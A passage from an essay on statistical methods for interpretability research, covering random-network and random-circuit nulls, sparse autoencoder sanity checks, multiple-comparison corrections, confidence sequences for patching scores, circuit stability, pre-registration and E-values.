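If the trained network were another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking with the B random networks. Its chance of coming first would be 1/(B + 1), which is also the smallest p-value the test can give. With 20 random networks, this is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05. If one random network does at least as well as the trained one, the p-value rises to 2/21, or 0.095. With 100 random networks, the minimum is 0.0099. The test is valid for any B, but a researcher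 who applies it to 12 layers and divides the threshold by 12 to correct for multiple comparisons needs at least 239 random networks for any layer to reach significance.

Using 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of the network, although later layers came closer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat the random versions only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, because the comparison measures only what the trained layers add. Many words are nearly always nouns or nearly always verbs, and random layers preserve a word's identity, so probes on the random versions can also predict parts of speech.

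Another experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia 160M. Here the random networks kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) but had random weights everywhere else. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained model's final layers did better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, yet the paper describes the improvement as slight. The gap is so many standard deviations wide because the random networks' scores varied so little. A small effect can have a very small p-value, so researchers should report the effect size as well as the p-value.

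### Which null to use

Each null preserves some features of the original and destroys others, so each removes a different rival explanation.

| Null | What it preserves | Explanation it removes if the real result is clearly better |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and inputs | The architecture and the text give this result without training |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The above, plus the token vectors | The information is already in the token vectors |
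| One layer re-initialised | The rest of the trained network | The result does not depend on what that layer learned |
| Activations rotated at random | Distances and angles between activations | Any other set of axes would do as well as these neurons |
| Labels shuffled | The activations and the number of each label | The method can fit arbitrary labels |
| Random directions | The size of the edit | Any edit this large has the same effect |
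| Random circuits | The number of edges | Any circuit this large performs as well |

A result can pass one of these tests and fail another. The sentiment probe on the random BERT would probably beat probes trained on shuffled labels, because it does predict sentiment. Comparing the trained BERT with random versions shows that the probe can succeed without BERT being trained. Re-initialising one layer is a narrower test. For example, Makelov and colleagues randomised a single MLP to test the subspace illusion.

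Some nulls are uninformative for some methods. Rotating the activations does not change how well a linear probe can do, because the probe can learn weights that undo the rotation. The trained network would score the same as its rotated nulls whether or not the claim being tested was true. The same rotation is a useful test of a claim about individual neurons, since it mixes each neuron with all the others.

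### Sparse autoencoders and random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied these ideas to SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. One version used Pythia's weights from before training. Others used random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, with or without the trained embeddings. As a control, they also ran the trained model with random noise in place of each token's vector, so that the same token had a different vector each time it occurred.

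They then took 100 latents from each SAE and had another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write a description of each from texts that activated it. The same model then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other passages activated the latent. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in smaller models.

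The noise control helps explain the overlap. High scores required each word to have a consistent vector, but not trained weights. In the random networks, latents tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. A latent that responds only to "Tuesday" is easy to describe, and a judge can easily apply the description. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens. Heap and colleagues' measure of this variety separated trained from random networks better than the interpretability scores did.

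They also suggest a reason why SAEs work on random networks. Suppose a token's vector is a sparse combination of features, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero and the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same few features are active but have different directions, so an SAE may still be able to find them. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random nonlinear layers can make activations sparser, and they leave open which effect is more important. Either way, the latents may accurately describe a random network's activations, but they are not evidence of something the network learned. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks.

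Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the language model. They trained SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 2B, but kept some of the SAEs' parameters at or near their random starting values. In some versions, they froze the decoder, which sets the latents' directions, or the encoder, which determines what activates each latent. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

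In the headline comparison, the random baselines scored about as well as fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting a concept from a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The editing test transfers latents from one city to another and checks, for instance, whether the model changes its answer about the country without changing its answer about the language.

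However, the soft-frozen version is only partly random. A unit vector that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a component of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 along any direction perpendicular to the starting one. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training can therefore move a soft-frozen latent much closer to a useful direction than a random direction would typically be, which makes its high scores less surprising.

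The frozen versions are a stricter null, and they did not match the trained SAEs on every measure. For one SAE design, they explained 58% to 60% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for the fully trained version and 79% for the soft-frozen one. For another design, a frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 on causal editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. But the same frozen decoder matched full training when predicting a concept from the single best latent, scoring 0.70. With more than 73,000 latents to choose from, some will track a concept by chance. The concept test therefore provides little evidence about whether the latents' directions are meaningful, while reconstruction and editing are more informative.

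Korznikov and colleagues also ran a positive control, a test in which there was something to find. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, four SAE designs all explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features that generated them. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

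### Random directions and random circuits

Researchers who steer a model by adding a direction to its activations need to know whether any change of that size would have the same effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had found that suppressing three Qwen latents together produced placeholder text, so they tested 50 random directions that distorted the residual stream by the same amount. A detector flagged 7 of 72 outputs (9.7%) as placeholder text when they suppressed the latents, but only 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) when they added random directions.

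The placeholders were therefore specific to those latents. Random directions still reduced the variety of words in the output by about a third, so if Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had looked only for general damage, they would have found it in both conditions. Uniformly random directions can also be too weak a baseline, because a trained network's activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Korznikov and colleagues tried both uniform random directions and ones that follow this pattern.

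Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) had already introduced formal tests of circuits against random alternatives in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They examined two circuits that Tracr had compiled into a network and four that researchers had discovered in trained networks, including the IOI circuit. They built each random circuit by joining random paths from the input to the output until the circuit reached a chosen size. They then tested whether each discovered circuit was more faithful to the full model than at least 90% of such circuits. With 100 random circuits and a 5% significance threshold, a discovered circuit must beat at least 96 of them to pass. The IOI circuit passed even against random circuits 90% of the size of the full model.

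The IOI circuit failed three stricter tests, which did not use random circuits as the standard for success. These tests checked whether a circuit performed as well as the full model, whether removing it eliminated the model's ability, and whether it had any unnecessary edges. The Tracr circuits behaved as expected, but removing about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges made little difference to its faithfulness. Together, the results suggest that the IOI circuit is much better than a random set of connections but is not the whole mechanism or a minimal version of it.

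Shi and colleagues also found that removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. But removing the IOI circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, though not when they were zeros. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found the same reversal when they ablated heads. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

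*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends this approach from circuits to probes and other kinds of explanation. It also makes a weakness of the earlier null easier to see. Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit through a long search, but the random circuits were not searched for, so the comparison doesn't show how good a circuit the same search could have found by chance. A harder test would repeat the search on networks with random weights and compare the best circuit from each with the IOI circuit. This test is worth running because, as the paper notes, exhaustive searches have found explanations even for small random networks.

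### What a comparison with a null can show

A positive result in a random network can be correct, and whether it counts against a claim about the trained network depends on the claim. If sentiment can be read from a layer of the random network, this does not contradict the claim that it can be read from the same layer of the trained one. It does undermine the claim that training produced the representation. Showing that the trained network uses the representation still requires an intervention such as patching.

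Beating a null rules out only one rival explanation. Trained weights differ from random ones in many ways, including their overall scale, and any of these could raise a score. Heap and colleagues found that networks with random weights at the trained scale resembled the trained network more closely than the untrained Pythia network did. A network trained on a different task might resemble it even more closely. A claim that a model has learned arithmetic, for example, would be more convincing if the model were compared with one trained on similar text without arithmetic.

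Beating random alternatives also does not establish a particular mechanism. The two IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found have few edges in common, but both would probably beat random circuits of the same size. The test could show that neither is an arbitrary set of connections, but not which of them, if either, describes how GPT-2 normally does the task.

Even with these limits, placebo tests transfer to interpretability unusually well, because researchers can make networks that certainly did not learn the task and can vary what each one keeps from the original. An epidemiologist has to search the medical literature for drugs that probably do not cause a disease, and nobody can rerun Ukraine's election with the same transmitters and no news. Rotating the activations or re-initialising one layer takes at most one run of the model, and none of the common nulls for probes requires retraining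 the model. Nulls for SAEs take more compute because each needs its own SAE. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor for each, so 20 nulls would take about ten days, or less with several processors.

Nulls are easy to make, so a researcher can try several and report only the ones that the result beats. Economists face a similar temptation with placebo tests. These tests were uncommon in leading economics journals in 2009 but then spread rapidly, according to Dreber, Johannesson and Yang, and Eggers and colleagues describe a widespread suspicion that researchers report them selectively. Bots and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what will count as a null result. In interpretability, researchers should also choose the null itself in advance, since a result that beats shuffled labels may not beat a random network.

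## Uncertainty, search and pre-registration

Choosing the null, the prompts, the heads or the metric after seeing the results can make a weak finding look strong. Patching removes confounding, but it doesn't remove this problem or the uncertainty that comes from testing a sample of prompts. Statisticians developed remedies for these problems with noisy data in mind, whereas a network with fixed weights is deterministic.

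### What is random in a deterministic network

The randomness comes mainly from the researcher's procedure. The effect of patching a head is exact for one pair of prompts, but the mean over 200 pairs would differ somewhat for a different 200 pairs. The researcher may also sample the interventions, for instance by drawing replacement values from random prompts. Some discovery algorithms start from random values and can return a different circuit on each run.

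The random seed used in training matters only for claims that go beyond one network, such as the claim that transformers the size of GPT-2 small learn Name Mover Heads. A study of one network has a sample size of one for that claim, however many prompts it uses. A claim about the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small itself does not depend on what another training run would have produced.

Computers also round their arithmetic, and the rounding can depend on how many inputs they process together. Kadu and colleagues measured this effect in their study of pairs of attention heads by rerunning experiments in reverse order and in batches of 7 instead of 16. The measured interaction typically changed by about 0.00003 logits, which is negligible for most purposes but decided the outcome of one of their tests.

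*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classifies variation across seeds, datasets and settings as estimation error. It distinguishes this from non-identifiability, which more sampling cannot remove.

### The cost of searching

Suppose that none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads has any average effect on a task, and a researcher tests each one at the 5% level. About seven heads (0.05 × 144 = 7.2) will still appear to have an effect. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is over 99.9%.

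The false positives are heads whose average effect is zero because they help on some prompts and hurt on others. Their effects cancel over the whole population of prompts but not in the sample. A head with no connection to the output would change nothing on any prompt, so no test would show an effect.

Searching for the head with the largest effect also exaggerates the size of that effect. If none of the 144 heads had any effect, and their estimates had independent sampling errors with the same standard error, the largest estimate would on average be about 2.6 standard errors above zero. An ordinary confidence interval around that estimate would be misleading because it does not adjust for choosing the largest of 144.

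The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error rate by the number of tests, so each head must pass at the 0.035% level. Asiaee recommends reporting corrected intervals alongside the uncorrected estimates so readers can see how much the search matters. A researcher can also choose the head on one set of prompts and measure it on another, which leaves only one test to report. In interpretability this usually takes only more runs of the model, whereas an economist might need a second trial.

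With enough prompts, even a head with a tiny average effect will pass a significance test, so an interval estimate of the effect's size is more useful.

### Intervals that allow repeated checking

Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF), produces such intervals for patching scores, interchange intervention accuracy and similar measures. The researcher declares which prompts and interventions the claim covers and chooses how to score each test from 0 to 1, for example by the share of the gap between the corrupted and clean outputs that a patch restores. The estimand is the average score over those prompts and interventions.

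If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, Hoeffding's bound gives an interval around the sample average with

half-width = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

where δ is the permitted chance of error, 0.05 for a 95% interval. A half-width of 0.05 requires n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²), or 738 tests. The bound holds for any independent scores between 0 and 1, whatever their distribution. Applying the Bonferroni correction for 144 heads raises the requirement only to 1,732 prompts, because δ enters through a logarithm.

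This interval is valid for one look at the data. But a researcher might check after 100 tests, again after 500, and stop when the result looks good. Every look is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. With an ordinary 95% interval based on the normal distribution, ten evenly spaced looks raise the chance of at least one miss from 5% to about 19%. If the researcher could keep checking forever, the interval would be certain to miss eventually.

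A confidence sequence repairs this. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. One way to build it is to divide the 5% among all the possible looks, giving the nth look an allowance of

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, these allowances add up to δ. The allowance is about 3% for the first look, 0.76% for the second and 0.03% for the tenth. Putting δₙ into Hoeffding's formula gives the interval for the nth look. The researcher can stop at any time, but the intervals are wider. After 738 tests the half-width is 0.109 instead of 0.05, and reaching 0.05 takes 4,172 tests.

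Hoeffding's bound is wasteful when the scores hardly vary, because it uses only their possible range. Asiaee therefore also uses a method based on betting. For each candidate value m of the true average, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. After a score Y, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(Y − m)

where λ is the bet, between −½ and ½, which the gambler must choose before seeing Y. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and a result called Ville's inequality puts the chance of ever reaching 20 units at no more than 1 in 20. The interval therefore excludes every m against which the gambler has reached 20.

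Suppose every score is 0.972 and the researcher wants to exclude an average of 0.90. At the maximum bet, each test multiplies the money by 1.036, so it passes 20 after 85 tests. The real method needs somewhat more tests because it starts with a bet of zero and adjusts the bet as scores come in.

Asiaee applied both methods to IOI circuits of different sizes in GPT-2 small by restoring each circuit's clean activations in a corrupted run. The table gives the number of tests needed to certify that average recovery was at least 0.90 or 0.95, with a limit of 2,000.

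| Circuit | Estimated recovery | 0.90, betting | 0.90, Hoeffding | 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 0.964 | 110 | Over 2,000 | 840 |
| 7 heads | 0.959 | 118 | Over 2,000 | 1,545 |
| 13 heads | 0.972 | 102 | 1,875 | 357 |

The betting method needed 102 tests to certify the 13-head circuit at 0.90, while the Hoeffding method needed 1,875. To check that the intervals remain valid under repeated looks, Asiaee ran 500 trials on an image-recognition network, checking the interval after every ten tests and stopping as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting intervals contained the true value 96.6% of the time.

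Testing two explanations on the same inputs and interventions helps when comparing them, because differences in difficulty cancel. Asiaee compared two ways of compressing the image network and found a difference in fidelity of 0.033. The Hoeffding interval of ±0.067 was too wide to rule out zero difference, but the betting interval of ±0.016 excluded it.

CIF also lets a researcher concentrate on interventions where the explanation seems likely to fail. This would bias the average score, so the method reweights the scores. For example, if the search makes an intervention twice as likely as the declared distribution does, its score counts half. The reweighting keeps the intervals valid, but Asiaee's experiments give little reason to expect targeted search to be faster. Plain random sampling needed the fewest tests at the median, both to show that a poor explanation fell below 0.70 (88, against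 118 and 201 for two targeted methods) and to certify a good one above 0.90 (1,217, against 3,800 and 1,708).

The intervals in the IOI table also cannot establish whether an explanation captures the relevant causal structure. The three Name Mover Heads pass the 0.90 threshold almost as quickly as the 13-head circuit, although they leave out the heads that determine which name to copy. Asiaee accepts this limit, writing that CIF addresses estimation and not this identification problem.

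### How much discovered circuits vary

CIF starts from a circuit that someone has already chosen. If an algorithm chooses the circuit, the circuit itself can change with the sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this variation in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*.

They first computed the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small, one prompt pair at a time. The standard deviation across pairs was often about half the mean. This is real variation in how much a connection matters from one sentence to the next, although they describe it as instability. Averaging deals with it quite well, since 100 prompts with that much variation give a standard error of only 5% of the mean.

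Measuring every connection exactly is slow, so most circuit searches use an approximation called edge attribution patching. It multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a very small change in that activation. The standard deviation of the resulting scores often exceeded their mean. The approximation also tended to give lower averages than the exact measurement, and using more prompts would not remove this error.

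Turning scores into a circuit makes small errors matter more, because each connection is either included or excluded. Suppose an algorithm keeps every connection that scores above 0.100, and one connection has a true average of 0.101 with a standard error of 0.005. It will be included about 58% of the time, so two careful researchers could easily disagree about whether to include it.

Méloux and colleagues measured the overall effect with the bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data by drawing prompts at random, with replacement, from the existing set. They drew 100 such datasets for each of three small language models and three tasks, and repeated the whole search on each dataset. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of the connections found in either circuit. At that rate, two circuits with 100 connections each would have about 72 in common.

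Circuits were more stable across newly generated datasets (79% overlap) and paraphrased prompts (80%). Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than individual connections are to sampling. But new datasets also introduce sampling error, so the difference in stability is hard to explain.

The bootstrap circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs on average, so the measured variation between circuits may be larger than it would be for faithful ones. But poor performance cannot explain all the disagreement between circuits. On the task about years, two settings of the same algorithm produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections in the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. These circuits differed from the full model about equally often (on 19% and 20% of inputs), yet shared only about three connections.

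Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 80% across at least 100 bootstrap samples. They acknowledge that instability does not prove non-identifiability, since small samples or the approximation may cause some of it. Stability does not prove uniqueness either. If a network has two interchangeable pathways, an algorithm that always tries the same one first would return that pathway every time, with 100% overlap.

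### Pre-analysis plans in economics

A bootstrap can show how the results vary with the data, but not how many metrics, thresholds and methods the researcher tried before settling on one. Economists and medical researchers limit this search through pre-registration, which means depositing a dated description of a study before seeing its data. A pre-analysis plan is more detailed and specifies the outcome, the sample, the exclusions, the statistical method and the result that would count as success.

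A researcher running a randomised trial of a training programme could look at employment or earnings, after one year or two, for men, women or everyone, which gives 12 possible analyses. If the programme had no effect and the analyses were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level. The real chance is lower because the analyses overlap, but a reader who saw only the best result would have no way to tell that it was picked from 12. Running the trial again could take years and cost millions, so researchers may never get a second dataset.

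In practice, whether pre-registration prevents this depends on how detailed it is. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. They looked for signs of p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until its result is significant) and publication bias (journals' tendency to publish significant results). Both can produce an excess of results just past the significance threshold.

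Pre-registration alone made no detectable difference. Many registrations contained no pre-analysis plan, or too little detail to restrict what the researchers did later. When there was a plan, the results were consistent with less p-hacking and less publication bias. This comparison is observational, and researchers who write plans may be more careful in other ways.

### When an experiment takes minutes

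Interpretability researchers can often repeat an experiment on new prompts the same afternoon. This weakens pre-registration, because a researcher can easily run the experiment privately, see the result and then write a plan that predicts it, and others would struggle to detect this. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) reports that both of its pilot experiments were run, and both verdicts written, within about 15 minutes. The authors had already filed their predictions in a version-control system, which dates every change. They call the timestamp "a record, not a gate". The timestamp can reveal a later change to a prediction, but it cannot show that no earlier, unrecorded run took place.

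Researchers may sincerely plan an analysis in advance and still leave an ambiguous record. Kadu and colleagues report that the registration and results for one of their secondary comparisons entered version control together, so nobody can verify which came first.

The same speed makes other safeguards stronger. Anyone with the model's weights can generate new prompts and check whether a result depended on a lucky sample. Researchers can do this within a single study by holding out prompts, and an independent team can do it afterwards without having to trust them. Economists can rarely check a result so easily, which is one reason they rely on pre-analysis plans.

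But new prompts only test whether a result depends on the old ones. Suppose a researcher tries noising and denoising, each with logits and with probabilities, and reports whichever combination makes a favourite head look most important. Head L9H6 ranks very differently under noising and denoising, and both ranks would probably hold on another thousand prompts from the same templates, so the selected result would replicate almost perfectly. Selective reporting in economics mostly turns noise into apparent effects, whereas in interpretability, where more prompts can remove most of the noise, it more often means picking the most convenient of several real effects.

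A pre-registered plan limits that kind of selection by fixing the metric, the threshold and the definition of failure. An independent team can also expose it, but only by making its own choices instead of rerunning the original code.

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied long calculations in which a language model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and does everything else correctly. Using 1,000 solutions from five models, they chose the layers that seemed to write the sign, a direction in activation space that represented it, and the pass marks for their tests. They then froze these choices and tested them once on 2,253 held-out solutions. Of the 29 checks, 23 passed, and the researchers reported all six failures.

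The misses were informative. In all five models, most of the wrong signs formed in the last quarter of the layers. Subtracting the sign direction there flipped 13 of 14 held-out errors of one type in Llama 3.3 70B but almost none in Phi-4, where the location was just as clear. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that knowing where a model makes a decision does not guarantee that one can change it there. With looser criteria, they could have treated Phi-4 as an exception or counted any small shift in its logits as a success.

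Their study also shows that new data are not always easy to get. Llama made only 43 usable sign errors on 1,294 integration problems, which left 21 for the held-out test. Researchers who study rare failures, compare separately trained models or rely on human ratings are closer to the economist's position, so a plan serves much the same purpose for them as it does in a clinical trial.

### A preregistered replication on the IOI circuit

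Kadu and colleagues used a plan to retest a finding from their own exploratory work. They had found that changing an S-Inhibition Head hardly altered the effect of a Name Mover Head whose output they held fixed. Before running the replication, they froze the prompts, the code for collecting the data and the code for analysing it. They used 24 new prompts, three from each of eight IOI templates that they had not used before, and set three criteria:

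- The typical change in the Name Mover's effect had to be below 0.10 logits in at least seven of the eight templates.
- The same change had to be below 1% of the full range of the Name Mover's effect, again in at least seven templates.
- The change had to be larger for the circuit's heads than for control heads with no known role in the task, and large enough in both groups to stand clear of rounding error.

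All eight templates met the first two criteria, with typical changes of 0.007 to 0.018 logits, or 0.5% to 0.9% of the range. However, the researchers had set both limits after the exploratory run. The first limit was about 14 times the typical change they had already seen, so exceeding it would have been surprising. The second was only a little over twice the earlier value, so it was a more serious test.

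The third criterion failed because of rounding. The changes had to be more than ten times the rounding error in at least 90% of runs for each group. They exceeded that threshold in all 281 runs for the circuit's heads, but in only 111 of 268 for the control heads. The typical change was about 50 times larger for the circuit's heads than for the controls, which could have been reported as a positive result if the plan had not required it to be counted as unresolved. Because all three criteria had to pass, Kadu and colleagues still describe the overall finding as exploratory.

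The new prompts made it much less likely that the small changes were specific to the original sentences. The plan mainly stopped the researchers from claiming more than their test could support. The replication was still not independent, because the same team used the same model, heads and method. Kadu and colleagues also report that two other registered hypotheses failed, including one predicting that a circuit found with one kind of patching would become much less faithful under another.

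### Other plans and their outcomes

Several other studies from 2026 fixed their predictions in advance and then published the failures. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), which examines why merging several models into one can go wrong, attached a probability to each of 14 predictions. Seven held, four failed and three had mixed results. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) predicted that a geometric property would be stronger in planes defined by active SAE features, and found the reverse. Having the opposite prediction on record makes it less likely that someone adjusted the analysis to get such a striking result.

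A plan can also allow for inconclusive tests. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) listed three possible conclusions before extending its pilot study of neuron descriptions from 40 neurons to 400. It also set rules for later tests in advance, and reported one outcome as "not shown" and another as "not resolved".

Recording a choice lets readers judge it, though it doesn't make the choice right. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026), a study of how small language models treat unfamiliar words, registered four hypotheses and did not correct for multiple testing. On its own, that would raise the chance of a false positive. But each hypothesis had to hold in all nine training conditions, which is much less likely to happen by chance than a single significant result.

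These examples do not show that pre-registration improves interpretability research in general. Researchers who pre-register may already be unusually willing to publish failures, and a comparison like Brodeur and colleagues' would need many more studies.

### Predictions from people outside the study

Alex Turner, Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer used predictions for a different purpose. Their team was studying a neural network that had learned to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top-right corner instead.

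The team had recorded its own predictions throughout the project, partly to guard against hindsight bias. Before publishing, it asked readers to do the same and promised to release the results whether or not they were impressive. Some questions had a clear test, such as whether a simple probe halfway through the network could locate the cheese with more than 70% accuracy. Others were about what the team would conclude, such as whether the network had a single goal, several goals that depended on the situation, or something stranger.

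In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later reported that the network had several context-dependent goals. They also identified eleven channels (sets of activations laid out like a map of the maze) that tracked the location of the cheese. By changing these channels, they could partly control where the network went.

The public questionnaire could not constrain the team's analysis, because the first phase of experiments was already complete. The team also had to judge the answers to some of the questions. Readers' predictions can show how surprising a result is. Finding several goals adds little if most informed readers already gave it a probability of 90%, but is much more informative if they gave it 10%. This only works if readers don't know the results, and one who posted predictions said they had already discussed the findings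 with the team.

### Exploratory research

Much of the best-known work in interpretability could not have followed a plan written in advance. When Wang and colleagues searched for the IOI circuit, each result determined what they looked at next. They could not have included the backup heads in a plan, because nobody knew those heads existed.

Exploration causes trouble only when researchers present its results as if they had predicted them. Wang and colleagues partly avoided this by deriving a new prediction from their finished account and then testing it. Someone who finds an unexpected attention head can do the same by choosing a metric and a threshold, writing down what would count as failure, and then testing the prediction on prompts that weren't used in the search.

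## Sensitivity analysis and generalisation

A plan written in advance fixes a researcher's choices, but it does not show whether the conclusion depends on them. Sensitivity analysis calculates how much a conclusion changes when an assumption or analysis choice changes. Epidemiologists developed it largely for one assumption they cannot test, that there are no unmeasured confounders. That version has almost no use in patching experiments, but checking sensitivity to the researcher's own choices is very useful there.

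### Smoking and the hidden gene

By the late 1950s, researchers had found that smokers were about nine times as likely as non-smokers to die of lung cancer, and Zwahlen gives a ratio of about 60 for heavy smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Researchers could not randomly assign people to smoke or rule out a gene they had not measured.

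In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and his co-authors worked out how strong such a confounder would have to be. Suppose that smoking is harmless, that a share p₁ of smokers and p₀ of non-smokers carry the gene, and that carriers have r times the usual risk of cancer. Smokers would then appear to have a higher risk by a factor of

(1 + (r − 1)p₁) / (1 + (r − 1)p₀)

However large r is, this never exceeds p₁/p₀. To produce a ratio of nine, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* (Díaz, Lee and colleagues, 2023) recounts that researchers looked for a confounder this strong, but every candidate had a much weaker link with smoking. The calculation helped establish the consensus that smoking causes lung cancer.

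Cornfield's argument assumed a single confounder with two possible values and no interaction with smoking. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived a bound that needs none of this. Let R_EU be the largest ratio by which any level of the confounder is more common among the exposed, and let R_UD be the largest ratio by which the confounder changes the risk of the outcome. Confounding can inflate the observed risk ratio by a factor of at most

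B = (R_EU × R_UD) / (R_EU + R_UD − 1)

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, condensed this into one number, the E-value. It is the minimum strength that a confounder would need on both sides to explain away a result completely. Setting both ratios equal to E, and B equal to the observed risk ratio RR, gives

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 2, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.41. To explain away the association, a confounder would have to be 3.41 times as common among the exposed and multiply the risk by 3.41. If one of these associations were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

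Hammond and Horn's early study of smoking found a risk ratio of 10.73, which has an E-value of 20.95. Observational studies suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected against cardiovascular disease, but Díaz and colleagues note that a confounder with an odds ratio of only 1.13 with the treatment could have explained this. Randomised trials later found that the therapy increased the risk, though some controversy remains.

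An E-value of 3.41 is reassuring only if no plausible confounder is that strong. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* therefore recommends that researchers name the confounders they have in mind and compare the E-value with known associations.

### Why a patching effect has no E-value

Suppose that a patch raises the share of prompts a model answers correctly from 30% to 60%. The ratio is 2, and the formula gives 3.41. But the same prompts appear in both conditions, so every property of the prompts is exactly as common with the patch as without it. R_EU is therefore 1, and

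B = (1 × R_UD) / (1 + R_UD − 1) = 1

The patch overwrites the activation, which cuts it off from everything that normally influences it. No confounder can therefore change the ratio, even one with an enormous effect on the output, so the E-value describes a confounder that cannot exist in this experiment.

Reporting the E-value anyway would mislead readers, who would take a high value as a sign that the claim is hard to overturn. A patch that raises accuracy from 1% to 20% has an E-value of about 39.5, nearly twice that of smoking. The E-value would be the same if the patch worked through a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs, or if the researcher had picked the prompts to make it look good, and these are the real threats to a patching claim.

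E-values make more sense for claims based only on observation. Suppose a model refuses 60% of the prompts for which a probe detects some property at a given layer, and 30% of the rest. The claim that this layer causes the refusals is open to ordinary confounding, because an earlier layer could influence both the detected property and the refusals. The E-value is again 3.41, but this is less reassuring than it would be in a study of people, since many activations in a network are close copies of one another. In the small network where H and B both copied the input, B was a perfect confounder for H, so even an infinite risk ratio would not have shown that H had any effect. A researcher who can run the model should patch the layer instead of calculating an E-value.

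Comparisons between released models are a better use of E-values, because an outsider usually cannot retrain the models. Suppose 12 of 20 models trained with a certain technique resist a jailbreak, compared with 6 of 20 trained without it. The developers who use the technique may also have better data or larger budgets. The risk ratio is 2, so a confounder would need a risk ratio of 3.41 with both the technique and resistance to explain the difference. But with so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.3. VanderWeele and Ding recommend calculating a second E-value for the end of the interval nearest to 1, and setting it to 1 if the interval includes 1. This interval does, so chance could explain the difference even without confounding.

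### Varying the researcher's own choices

Díaz and colleagues distinguish sensitivity to causal assumptions, which cannot be tested with data, from sensitivity to testable statistical choices. The epidemiological reporting guideline *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* uses "sensitivity analysis" for both, and lists inclusion criteria, outcome definition and the handling of missing data among the things to vary.

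Social scientists sometimes do this systematically with a specification curve. They list every defensible version of an analysis, run them all, and plot the estimates from smallest to largest, marking the choices behind each one. A reader can then see whether the headline result is typical or depends on a few particular choices. A patching study with three replacement values, two metrics, two patching directions and five prompt templates has 60 versions. An interpretability researcher can also generate new data for each version, whereas an economist has to run them all on the same records.

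#### Replacement value and metric

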